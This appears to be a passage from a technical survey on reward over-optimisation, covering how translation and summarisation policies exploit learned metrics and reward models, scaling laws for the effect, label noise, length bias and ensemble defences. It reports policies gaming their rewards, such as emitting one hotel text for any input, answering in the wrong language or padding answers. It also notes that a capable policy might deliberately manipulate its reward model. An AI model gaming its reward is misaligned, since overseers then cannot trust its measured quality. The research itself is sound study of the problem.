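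Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in fragments. One summary of a motor-racing story ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained network's summary of the same story scored 41.6. ROUGE does not measure whether words form sentences, so a stray fragment can raise the score if its words occur in the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

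Adding imitation to the reward kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain and removed the loss in readability, probably because human summaries rarely end in fragments, so imitating them makes such endings less likely. The raters gave the combined method slightly better marks than imitation alone, but the differences are only about 0.3 points and have no reported margin of error.

A better training algorithm can raise the metric further without showing that the text itself is better. In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) sampled 12 translations per sentence and standardised their rewards within each set, as GRPO later did. They also gave less weight to translations that were much more or much less probable than the set's median. They used sentence-level BLEU as the reward and tested the system by having it always choose the most likely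 next word. Average BLEU over nine translation tasks rose from 25.9 to 27.8, compared with 26.8 for minimum risk training and 25.8 for REINFORCE. Policies trained on different metrics also behaved differently and made gains specific to the metric they were trained on. A two-point BLEU gain from training on BLEU therefore cannot count as the same improvement in quality as two points gained another way.

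### Translations that match any reference

Unlike BLEU, newer metrics such as BLEURT and COMET can recognise that "postponed" and "put off" mean the same, because they are pretrained language models further trained to predict human ratings of translations. This makes them, in effect, reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations, where the task was to pick the one people had rated higher. CometKiwi did about as well as the test's two best reward models on German, and better than them on Chinese.

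A metric can agree with people on ordinary translations and still be unsafe to train on. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained translation systems by imitation, then applied minimum risk training with one of six metrics at a time and tracked scores on the other five. When they trained an English–German system on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became strongly negative.

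The system translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the English source. BLEURT compares an output only with the reference, not with the source. It scored the hotel text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you", on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation.

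They measured the collapse by the entropy of the outputs. The entropy is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 translations are different, and the human references have the same entropy. After training on BLEURT, it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to using about 96 sentences equally often.

BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, had a similar flaw. A German–English system trained with it as the reward often produced only "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Yan and colleagues suspect that this kind of metric gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. They trace BLEURT's flaw partly to the data, because the English–German training corpus contains many hotel reviews. These reviews made the hotel text easy for the system to produce, and BLEURT's own training data may have included similar material. In the experiments with faulty verifiers, a trigger also did more damage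 if the policy already produced it at the start of training.

The flaw depended on the language. Training on BLEURT also ruined translations from English into Chinese, but it raised COMET scores as well for translations into English. Adding imitation learning or combining BLEURT with a second metric prevented the collapse in English–German translation.

The result of training on COMET is harder to interpret. On English–German, COMET rose by 13 per cent and another learned metric, UniTE, by 11 per cent, while BLEU fell by 15 per cent. The system may have learned to express the right meaning in different words, which wrongly lowers the BLEU score. Or COMET and UniTE may share a flaw, since both start from the language model XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same starting model agree more closely than others, and they warn that their method cannot detect a flaw that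 all the metrics share. We cannot tell which explanation is right from their comparisons between metrics.

### Training without reference translations

Unlike COMET and BLEURT, quality estimation scores a translation from the source sentence alone. Developers can therefore train on any text in the source language, which helps with languages that have few existing translations. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used three quality-estimation models as rewards. For each sentence, the method samples eight translations and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. The update is the same as in REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the best of the eight and 0 for the rest.

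He et al. trained two models, LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B, on two groups of languages. One group had plenty of training data (English with Chinese and German), and the other had less (English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech). With the first quality-estimation model as the reward, they saw over-optimisation in three of the four combinations of model and language group. The reward kept rising while BLEURT, which was not used in training, fell. In two of the three, BLEURT rose before it fell, so stopping early could still produce a better system. In the third, it fell from the start.

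The researchers read the outputs to find the cause. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky received a reward of 2.84. A version that added invented advice, such as never drinking alone, received 5.60, and a German translation received 4.58. Outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare early in training but could spread quickly later.

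He and colleagues therefore set the reward of any sampled translation to minus infinity if the ratio of its length to the source's length was outside an acceptable range, or if a language-identification program detected the wrong language. The table gives average BLEURT on the test sets with the same reward model.

| Model and languages | Before | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
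| LLaMA, more data | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA, less data | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, more data | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB, less data | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The penalty changed little for LLaMA but turned a loss of 18 points into a gain of more than 6 for NLLB on the languages with less data. It can still miss invented content in a translation of normal length in the right language, and language identification is unreliable for very rare languages.

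In the run that failed, COMET did not reveal the problem. Its average rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT's fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The whole rise came from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET went from 57.3 to 73.8 and BLEURT from 43.4 to 30.1. COMET fell on the other three directions combined. Reading the outputs confirmed the decline that BLEURT had shown, because many were in the wrong language. COMET and the quality-estimation model are similar in design, and He and colleagues suggest that both were vulnerable to this error. Yan and colleagues had shown how badly BLEURT could fail as a reward, but it was a useful check here because the system was not trained to maximize it and it did not share the weaknesses that training exploited.

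Professional translators then compared LLaMA's translations from before and after training with the penalty. They judged the new translation at least as good in 92.5 per cent of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese into English. Because these figures include ties, they show that training rarely made a translation worse, but not how often it made one better. The translators assessed only this language pair, not the languages with less data, where metric scores rose most.

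### A newer reward and its loopholes

Better metrics have not removed the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on source sentences without reference translations. Their main reward was MetricX, which agreed best with human ratings in a 2024 comparison of quality-estimation metrics. It scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

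MetricX gave four flawed outputs scores close to the top of its scale when a model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. It gave −2.05 to a translation with an invented extra clause, −2.36 to a fluent Korean translation, −2.91 to an output that contained the translation twice, and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. xCOMET, a metric from a different developer, gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100, so the two metrics share at least this flaw. A copy of the source sentence can even get a perfect score, and in some languages training led models to repeat the source.

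Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] \text{MetricX}+20\cdot\dfrac{2PR}{P+R} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. $P$ is the number of matches divided by the length of the translation, and $R$ is the same number divided by the length of the source. Suppose a translation has exactly one matching word for each of the ten words in its source. The second term is then 20. Adding five unmatched words to the translation lowers $P$ to 0.67 and the term to 16. This 4-point loss is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the four faulty outputs under MetricX.

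The new term could also be exploited, because a word copied from the source matches itself very well. Training could therefore produce sentences that mixed two languages, and the language-identification program often failed to detect them. Liu and colleagues used another program to find passages in a second language and removed them before matching the words.

They report that the resulting models clearly beat LLaMAX, a strong open model for many languages, across 1,414 pairs of source and target language. They scored the translations with a version of BLEU, xCOMET, MetricX and the language model Gemini 3 Flash, and added a human evaluation. With so many pairs, most of the evidence has to come from automatic scores. MetricX served as both a reward and an evaluation metric, although in evaluation it also received a reference translation. The evaluation gave the lowest possible score to translations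 in the wrong language, which prevents the most obvious way to get an undeserved high score. But it identified languages with the same program as the reward, so if that program confuses two related languages, the training and the evaluation contain the same mistake.

### How much a second metric can confirm

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies metric interference, which occurs when the same or a related metric is used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Its main experiments involve no reinforcement learning. A translation model produces 20 candidates for each sentence, and the system keeps the one that a metric scores as most similar to the others. The table gives results for English–Chinese. MetricX counts errors here, so lower is better.

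| How the system chooses | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest next word | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| By COMET, from 20 candidates | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT, from 20 candidates | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT scores are each highest for the system that used that metric. A COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90 per cent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that estimate far too optimistic when the translations were selected using COMET.

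They tested this with human scores from a 2024 translation competition, comparing GPT-4, which did not use COMET for selection, with a system that did. That system's COMET advantage over GPT-4 was larger than the human scores justified. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, a metric that compares letter sequences, though less strongly, so evaluating with a different but related metric is also biased.

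The effect was milder when a metric was used only to select training examples. By most metrics, the selection helped, but each metric still tended to give relatively higher scores to the system trained on examples selected with it. Pombal and colleagues expect training on a metric to distort evaluation less than direct selection does. However, training can make a rare output common, as happened with the hotel text, whereas direct selection is limited to outputs the model already produces.

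A simple calculation shows what agreement between two metrics leaves open. Suppose that each metric's score is the sum of true quality $q$, an error $s$ that both metrics share, and a separate error $e$:

$$M_1=q+s+e_1,\qquad M_2=q+s+e_2$$

The parts are independent and normally distributed. Each separate error has a variance of 0.5, and each metric has a total variance of 2. If a developer selects translations by $M_1$ and raises the average of $M_1$ by 2, the averages of $q$ and $s$ rise by the variances of $q$ and $s$, respectively.

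| Variance of quality | Variance of shared error | Correlation of the metrics | Rise in $M_2$ | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation of 0.75 comes from Pombal and colleagues, who measured it between COMET and BLEURT on individual sentences. The two metrics give the same results in all three rows, although the gain in quality is three times as large in the first row as in the last. More test sentences would not help distinguish these cases, but human ratings would, provided the raters do not also make the error that the metrics share.

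Quality rises in every row because the shared error is independent of quality. If the shared error is largest on bad outputs, both metrics can rise while quality falls, as seems to have happened in the Czech–Ukrainian run of He and colleagues.

Agreement between metrics rules out errors that only the training metric makes. The hotel text would have failed a check by any of the other metrics Yan and colleagues used. When metrics disagree, at least one is wrong about the change, but the disagreement does not show which. A moderate fall in BLEU after training on a learned metric may come from harmless rewording, but a fall to zero cannot.

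Learned translation metrics are likely to share errors. As He and colleagues point out, most of the strong open ones are trained on the same human ratings, which come from the annual WMT translation competitions. Developers also use WMT tests to choose between metrics, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that these tests favour metrics that give more weight to meaning than to fluency, so this bias passes into later metrics. The paper also finds a considerable bias towards meaning in the largest version of CometKiwi and a better balance in a version of MetricX.

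Researchers can reduce the problem by evaluating outputs with methods other than the metric used to select them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi only to select translations. It evaluates them with five other metrics, two of which count matching words or letters, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese.

Pombal and colleagues propose a statistical correction for cases without human ratings. For example, they train a model to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that did not use COMET. The model's prediction then replaces the inflated COMET score of the affected system. On the 2024 competition data, this matched human rankings better than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction can remove inflation specific to COMET, but not errors that the other metrics share.

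## Measuring the over-optimisation of learned reward models

A reward model trained on human comparisons can be tested directly by having the same people judge the policy trained with it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts. As training raised the reward, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Human judgements are too expensive to trace this rise and fall in detail, so most later studies replace the human judges with another model.

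### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons. For each one, a rater read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Even so, two raters agreed on only 72 per cent of the pairs they both judged, and two researchers agreed on 73 per cent.

Suppose one summary in each pair is better and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $(1-p)^2+p^2$, which is 0.72 when $p$ is about 0.17, so raters who disagree on 28 per cent of pairs may each be wrong on only about 17 per cent. A majority of three raters would be wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time. If researchers make as many mistakes as raters, the majority should match a researcher's choice in 78 per cent of cases. Stiennon and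 colleagues measured 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a single rater, which suggests that much of the disagreement behaves like random error. The calculation cannot reveal mistakes that raters and researchers share.

The reward model was a language model that had already learned to write summaries by imitation, with an added layer that outputs a single number. It was fitted to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model. PPO then trained the policy on this reward with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

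Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an earlier reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the references. The reward model's scores predict how often people would prefer each policy's summaries. The policies improved under light optimisation. With further optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than predicted. This rate then fell, until higher scores went with lower human preference.

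One of the heavily optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length in the task, training had therefore made each token about 180 times as probable on average. The two final policies had KL divergences of 18 and 14. A divergence of 18 corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 per token.

### Best-of-n selection

There is a simpler way to optimise a reward, which is to sample $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Best-of-n selection needs no training, so it shows what a reward model's errors do without the complications of a policy-gradient algorithm. Its KL divergence also has an exact formula. Let $F$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output is selected if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $nF^{n-1}$. If no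 two outputs have the same score, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nF^{n-1}\log\big(nF^{n-1}\big)\,dF=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 samples to compare their reward models with ROUGE, the word-matching metric. Summaries selected by ROUGE reached their best quality with fewer samples, but even then people liked them much less than the best summaries selected by a reward model. When best-of-n selection and PPO reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved much further from the starting policy.

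### A gold reward model in place of people

Fitting a curve takes many measurements, each based on many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treats its scores as the true reward. This gold reward model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions, and was trained on human comparisons.

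The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher score as preferred.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of these labels.
4. The researchers optimised the policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n selection, and measured the result with the gold model.

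The gold score rose and then fell even though the labels contained no random errors. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better one, so every gap between the proxy and gold scores came from what the proxy had failed to learn.

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. They found that two formulas fit the results well:

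$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial, not from a theory. They settled on the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The second formula cannot be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

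### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n selection, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$ gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$ gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

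In an invented example, $\beta=0.2$ for both methods, with $\alpha=0.8$ for best-of-n selection and $\alpha=0.5$ for reinforcement learning. These values reproduce the pattern that Gao and colleagues describe, in which reinforcement learning peaks later and somewhat higher.

| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
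| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | – | – | 0.90 |
| 64 | – | – | 0.67 |
| 144 | – | – | 0.04 |

The gain from best-of-n selection peaks at a KL divergence of 4, and the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 20. Best-of-n selection would lose its whole gain at a divergence of 16, but reaching that point would take an impractical 24 million samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run about quadruples the divergence.

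A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and these changes add to the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The table therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is safer at a given KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, as they had in the human judgements of Stiennon and colleagues.

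### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. They link $\alpha$ to errors that are independent of quality. If these errors and the gold scores are normally distributed, the errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the earlier calculation with two metrics, but they cannot make it fall.

The fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think it happens mainly because the policy's outputs stop resembling the reward model's training data, so patterns that held in those data, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold. They link this mostly to $\beta$. Their explanation agrees with the theory of Kwa and colleagues, in which light-tailed errors do harm only if they depend on quality, but the experiments did not test the explanation separately.

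The same reasoning suggests collecting new labels as the policy changes. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model and the same coefficients, the formula becomes $d\,(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$. In the example, four rounds would raise the gold score at the single-round peak from 0.90 to 2.14. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

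### Larger models and more data

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for all sizes of reward model, while $\beta$ fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The peak depends exponentially on $\beta$, so even a modest fall can have a large effect. If $\beta$ in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and the highest gold score rises from 0.90 to 1.55.

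More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes through the same comparisons lowered the average to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

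Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence that a larger policy is not necessarily better at exploiting a reward model, but it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that a much more capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, and that their curves might then no longer apply.

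### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score there. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much like ending training sooner.

This limits how well the penalty can prevent over-optimisation. In the example, a penalty that holds the policy at a KL divergence of 20 gives the best possible result, while one that holds it at 64 loses a quarter of the gain. The proxy score does not show which of the two a developer has chosen. Finding the peak takes human judgements or some other independent measure, which a developer could also use to decide when to stop training.

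Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO limits each update, which also slows the growth of the KL divergence. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a similar trade-off with smaller open models. They used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on single reward models. A KL coefficient of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the final gold score.

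### From noisy labels to a flawed reward model

Gao and colleagues left out label noise, although real raters often disagree. Coste and colleagues therefore used the same design but reversed a quarter of the labels at random. They chose this figure because studies report that human raters agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time. By the earlier calculation, two raters who each err 25 per cent of the time agree 62.5 per cent of the time, which is near the bottom of that range.

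If there were unlimited data, random reversals would not change which output the reward model prefers. Suppose people prefer output $a$ to output $b$ with probability $P$ and a label is reversed with probability $p$. The share of labels in favour of $a$ is then $p+(1-2p)P$, the same straight line as for a verifier with two equal error rates. A reward model that learns this share gives $a$ a smaller lead:

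| True lead in score | Labels for the better output | With 25% reversed | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

The outputs keep the same ranking, but the reward model no longer separates poor outputs from terrible ones well. Smaller gaps between rewards also weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty.

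Limited data cause a more serious problem. When two outputs are close in quality, a 25 per cent error rate in the labels roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which is better. Rare features may never appear in that many. Suppose that 1,000 different phrases make an answer worse, and that each occurs in five comparisons, always in the worse answer. If 25 per cent of labels are reversed, about 100 of these phrases will be in the answer labelled better in at least three of their five comparisons, and a reward model may learn to favour them.

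Random errors in the labels thus become systematic errors in the reward model, which inflates the reward by the same amount every time the policy uses one of the phrases. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, simulated noise that was new with each rating.

In experiments by Coste and colleagues, policies over-optimised single reward models both with and without label noise. With best-of-n selection, combining five reward models raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent without noise and 75 per cent with it. The five models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. Because combining them helped so much, some of the errors caused by noise must differ from one training run to the next.

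### Finding and reversing bad labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also looked for wrong labels in real data, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the difference across the models. This average was negative for about 25 per cent of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

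That share is plausible. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 per cent of pairs, which would mean each group errs 25 per cent of the time if their errors are independent and equally frequent. As a further check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs from a validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest positive average, 54.4 per cent of those with an average near zero, and 16.4 per cent of the 500 with the most negative average.

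They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the data useful. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, 25 per cent in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in the Reddit data. It then trained policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Policies trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

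Stiennon and colleagues had less success with cleaning. Leaving out comparisons the rater felt unsure about lowered their reward model's accuracy, and leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help. They discarded labels, while Wang and colleagues reversed them, which keeps the information in a label that is usually wrong. Stiennon's raters were also more closely supervised, so there were probably fewer bad labels to find.

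Reversing labels is risky because it treats the reward models' scores as more reliable than the rater's choice. If all ten models favour long replies, they will score the long reply higher whenever a person rightly chose a short one, and reversing that label strengthens the bias. GPT-4's judgements suggest that most of the labels that strongly conflicted with the models' scores were wrong, unless GPT-4 has the same bias.

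Real labelling errors also depend on the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that traditional methods for noisy labels are poorly suited to preferences because they usually assume every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates how likely each comparison's label is to be reversed, using features such as the difference between the two replies' scores.

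### Length

The best-documented systematic error in reward models is a preference for long outputs. Stiennon and colleagues measured this preference by asking people to improve existing summaries, then having other people and the reward model compare each edited summary with the original.

| Effect of the edit | People prefer the edit | Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) prefers the edit |
|---|---|---|
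| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model matched people when an improvement added text, but missed many improvements that removed it. (The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures for shorter summaries, 76.4 and 62.6 per cent.)

A reward model's bias towards length is hard to correct because longer summaries are often better. They cover more of the post, and people in this task preferred them for it. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicts people's choices from the policy that wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered their largest policy's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65 per cent. Length accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over imitation.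 Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the task's 48-token limit left the policy little room to exploit the bias.

Without such a limit, the problem can get worse. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with InstructGPT, optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. They explain that length may correlate with quality in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding doesn't improve an answer. Alternatively, length may help up to a point that the training data never reach, so the reward model never learns where the benefit ends.

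*A Long Way to Go* (2023) is about correlations with length in training from human feedback. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also list formatting, emojis and particular word sequences among the patterns that policies exploit.

Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to methods such as DPO. The correction changed the relation between KL divergence and quality, but quality still declined under heavy optimisation, possibly more than without it. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which may be one reason why quality peaks early when the reward model is small.

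### Tests with other gold standards

The same 2024 study also partly replicates the work of Gao and colleagues. It used GPT-4 in place of a gold reward model and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's output to a human answer. The formula $d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, fitting the policy directly to a limited set of comparisons can evidently lead to the same rise and fall.

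A revision from September 2026 addresses the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence and $p$ the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

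$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the KL divergence, because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the very best outputs. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of $N$ normally distributed values lies on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

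Under this bound, a KL divergence much larger than $\log(2pM)$ brings no further benefit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that threshold by only $\log 2$, or about 0.7. The bound describes the best that any policy could do with the data, so it levels off at KL divergences where real policies get worse.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. A curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The curve also fitted well when they drew each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap in gold scores. This changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, mostly for answers of similar quality.

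There is strong evidence that growth is slow, but weaker evidence that it follows a square root. For the smallest proxy, $a+b\log M$ fitted almost as well as the square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They optimised by best-of-n selection and by reweighting a fixed set of outputs to approximate the optimum under a KL penalty, neither of which involves policy-gradient training.

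### Errors shared with the gold model

A gold reward model makes over-optimisation easier to measure, but it also makes errors. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. From 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. Measured by the gold score, heavier optimisation improved the answer, even though "A sponge" was correct.

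Proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they can also learn its systematic errors. If the gold model favours long answers, a proxy that favours them too is counted as correct, and a policy that pads its answers appears to improve. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture. This may make the gold model easier for a proxy to imitate than people are, in which case over-optimisation would look milder and appear to start later than it really does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated and that their results might therefore not transfer to real settings.

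Later studies reduced the overlap between gold and proxy models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen, a separately developed model family. However, the gold model is still a language model, and models from different developers can make the same mistakes. MetricX and xCOMET, for example, both gave high scores to a translation that was in Korean instead of Chinese.

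The human judgements collected by Stiennon and colleagues support the general shape, a rise followed by a fall, but cover too few policies to confirm either formula or locate the peak precisely. A developer who uses a gold-model experiment to choose a safe KL divergence may therefore train past the point where people most prefer the outputs.

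## Defences against over-optimisation and how they were tested

A developer who can't tell when the true reward peaks can still try to raise or delay the peak. Defences can change the reward model, the reward used in training, the policy's objective, or the cycle of collecting labels and retraining. Most of the evidence for them comes from automatic judges, which may share the errors that the defences are meant to remove.

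### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them is a warning that a high score may be undeserved. Coste and colleagues combined the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

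In this invented example, three reward models score four answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Unusual and excellent | 1.5 | 1.9, 0.8, 1.8 | 1.50 | 0.8 | 1.38 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Padded list | 0.3 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 1.60 |

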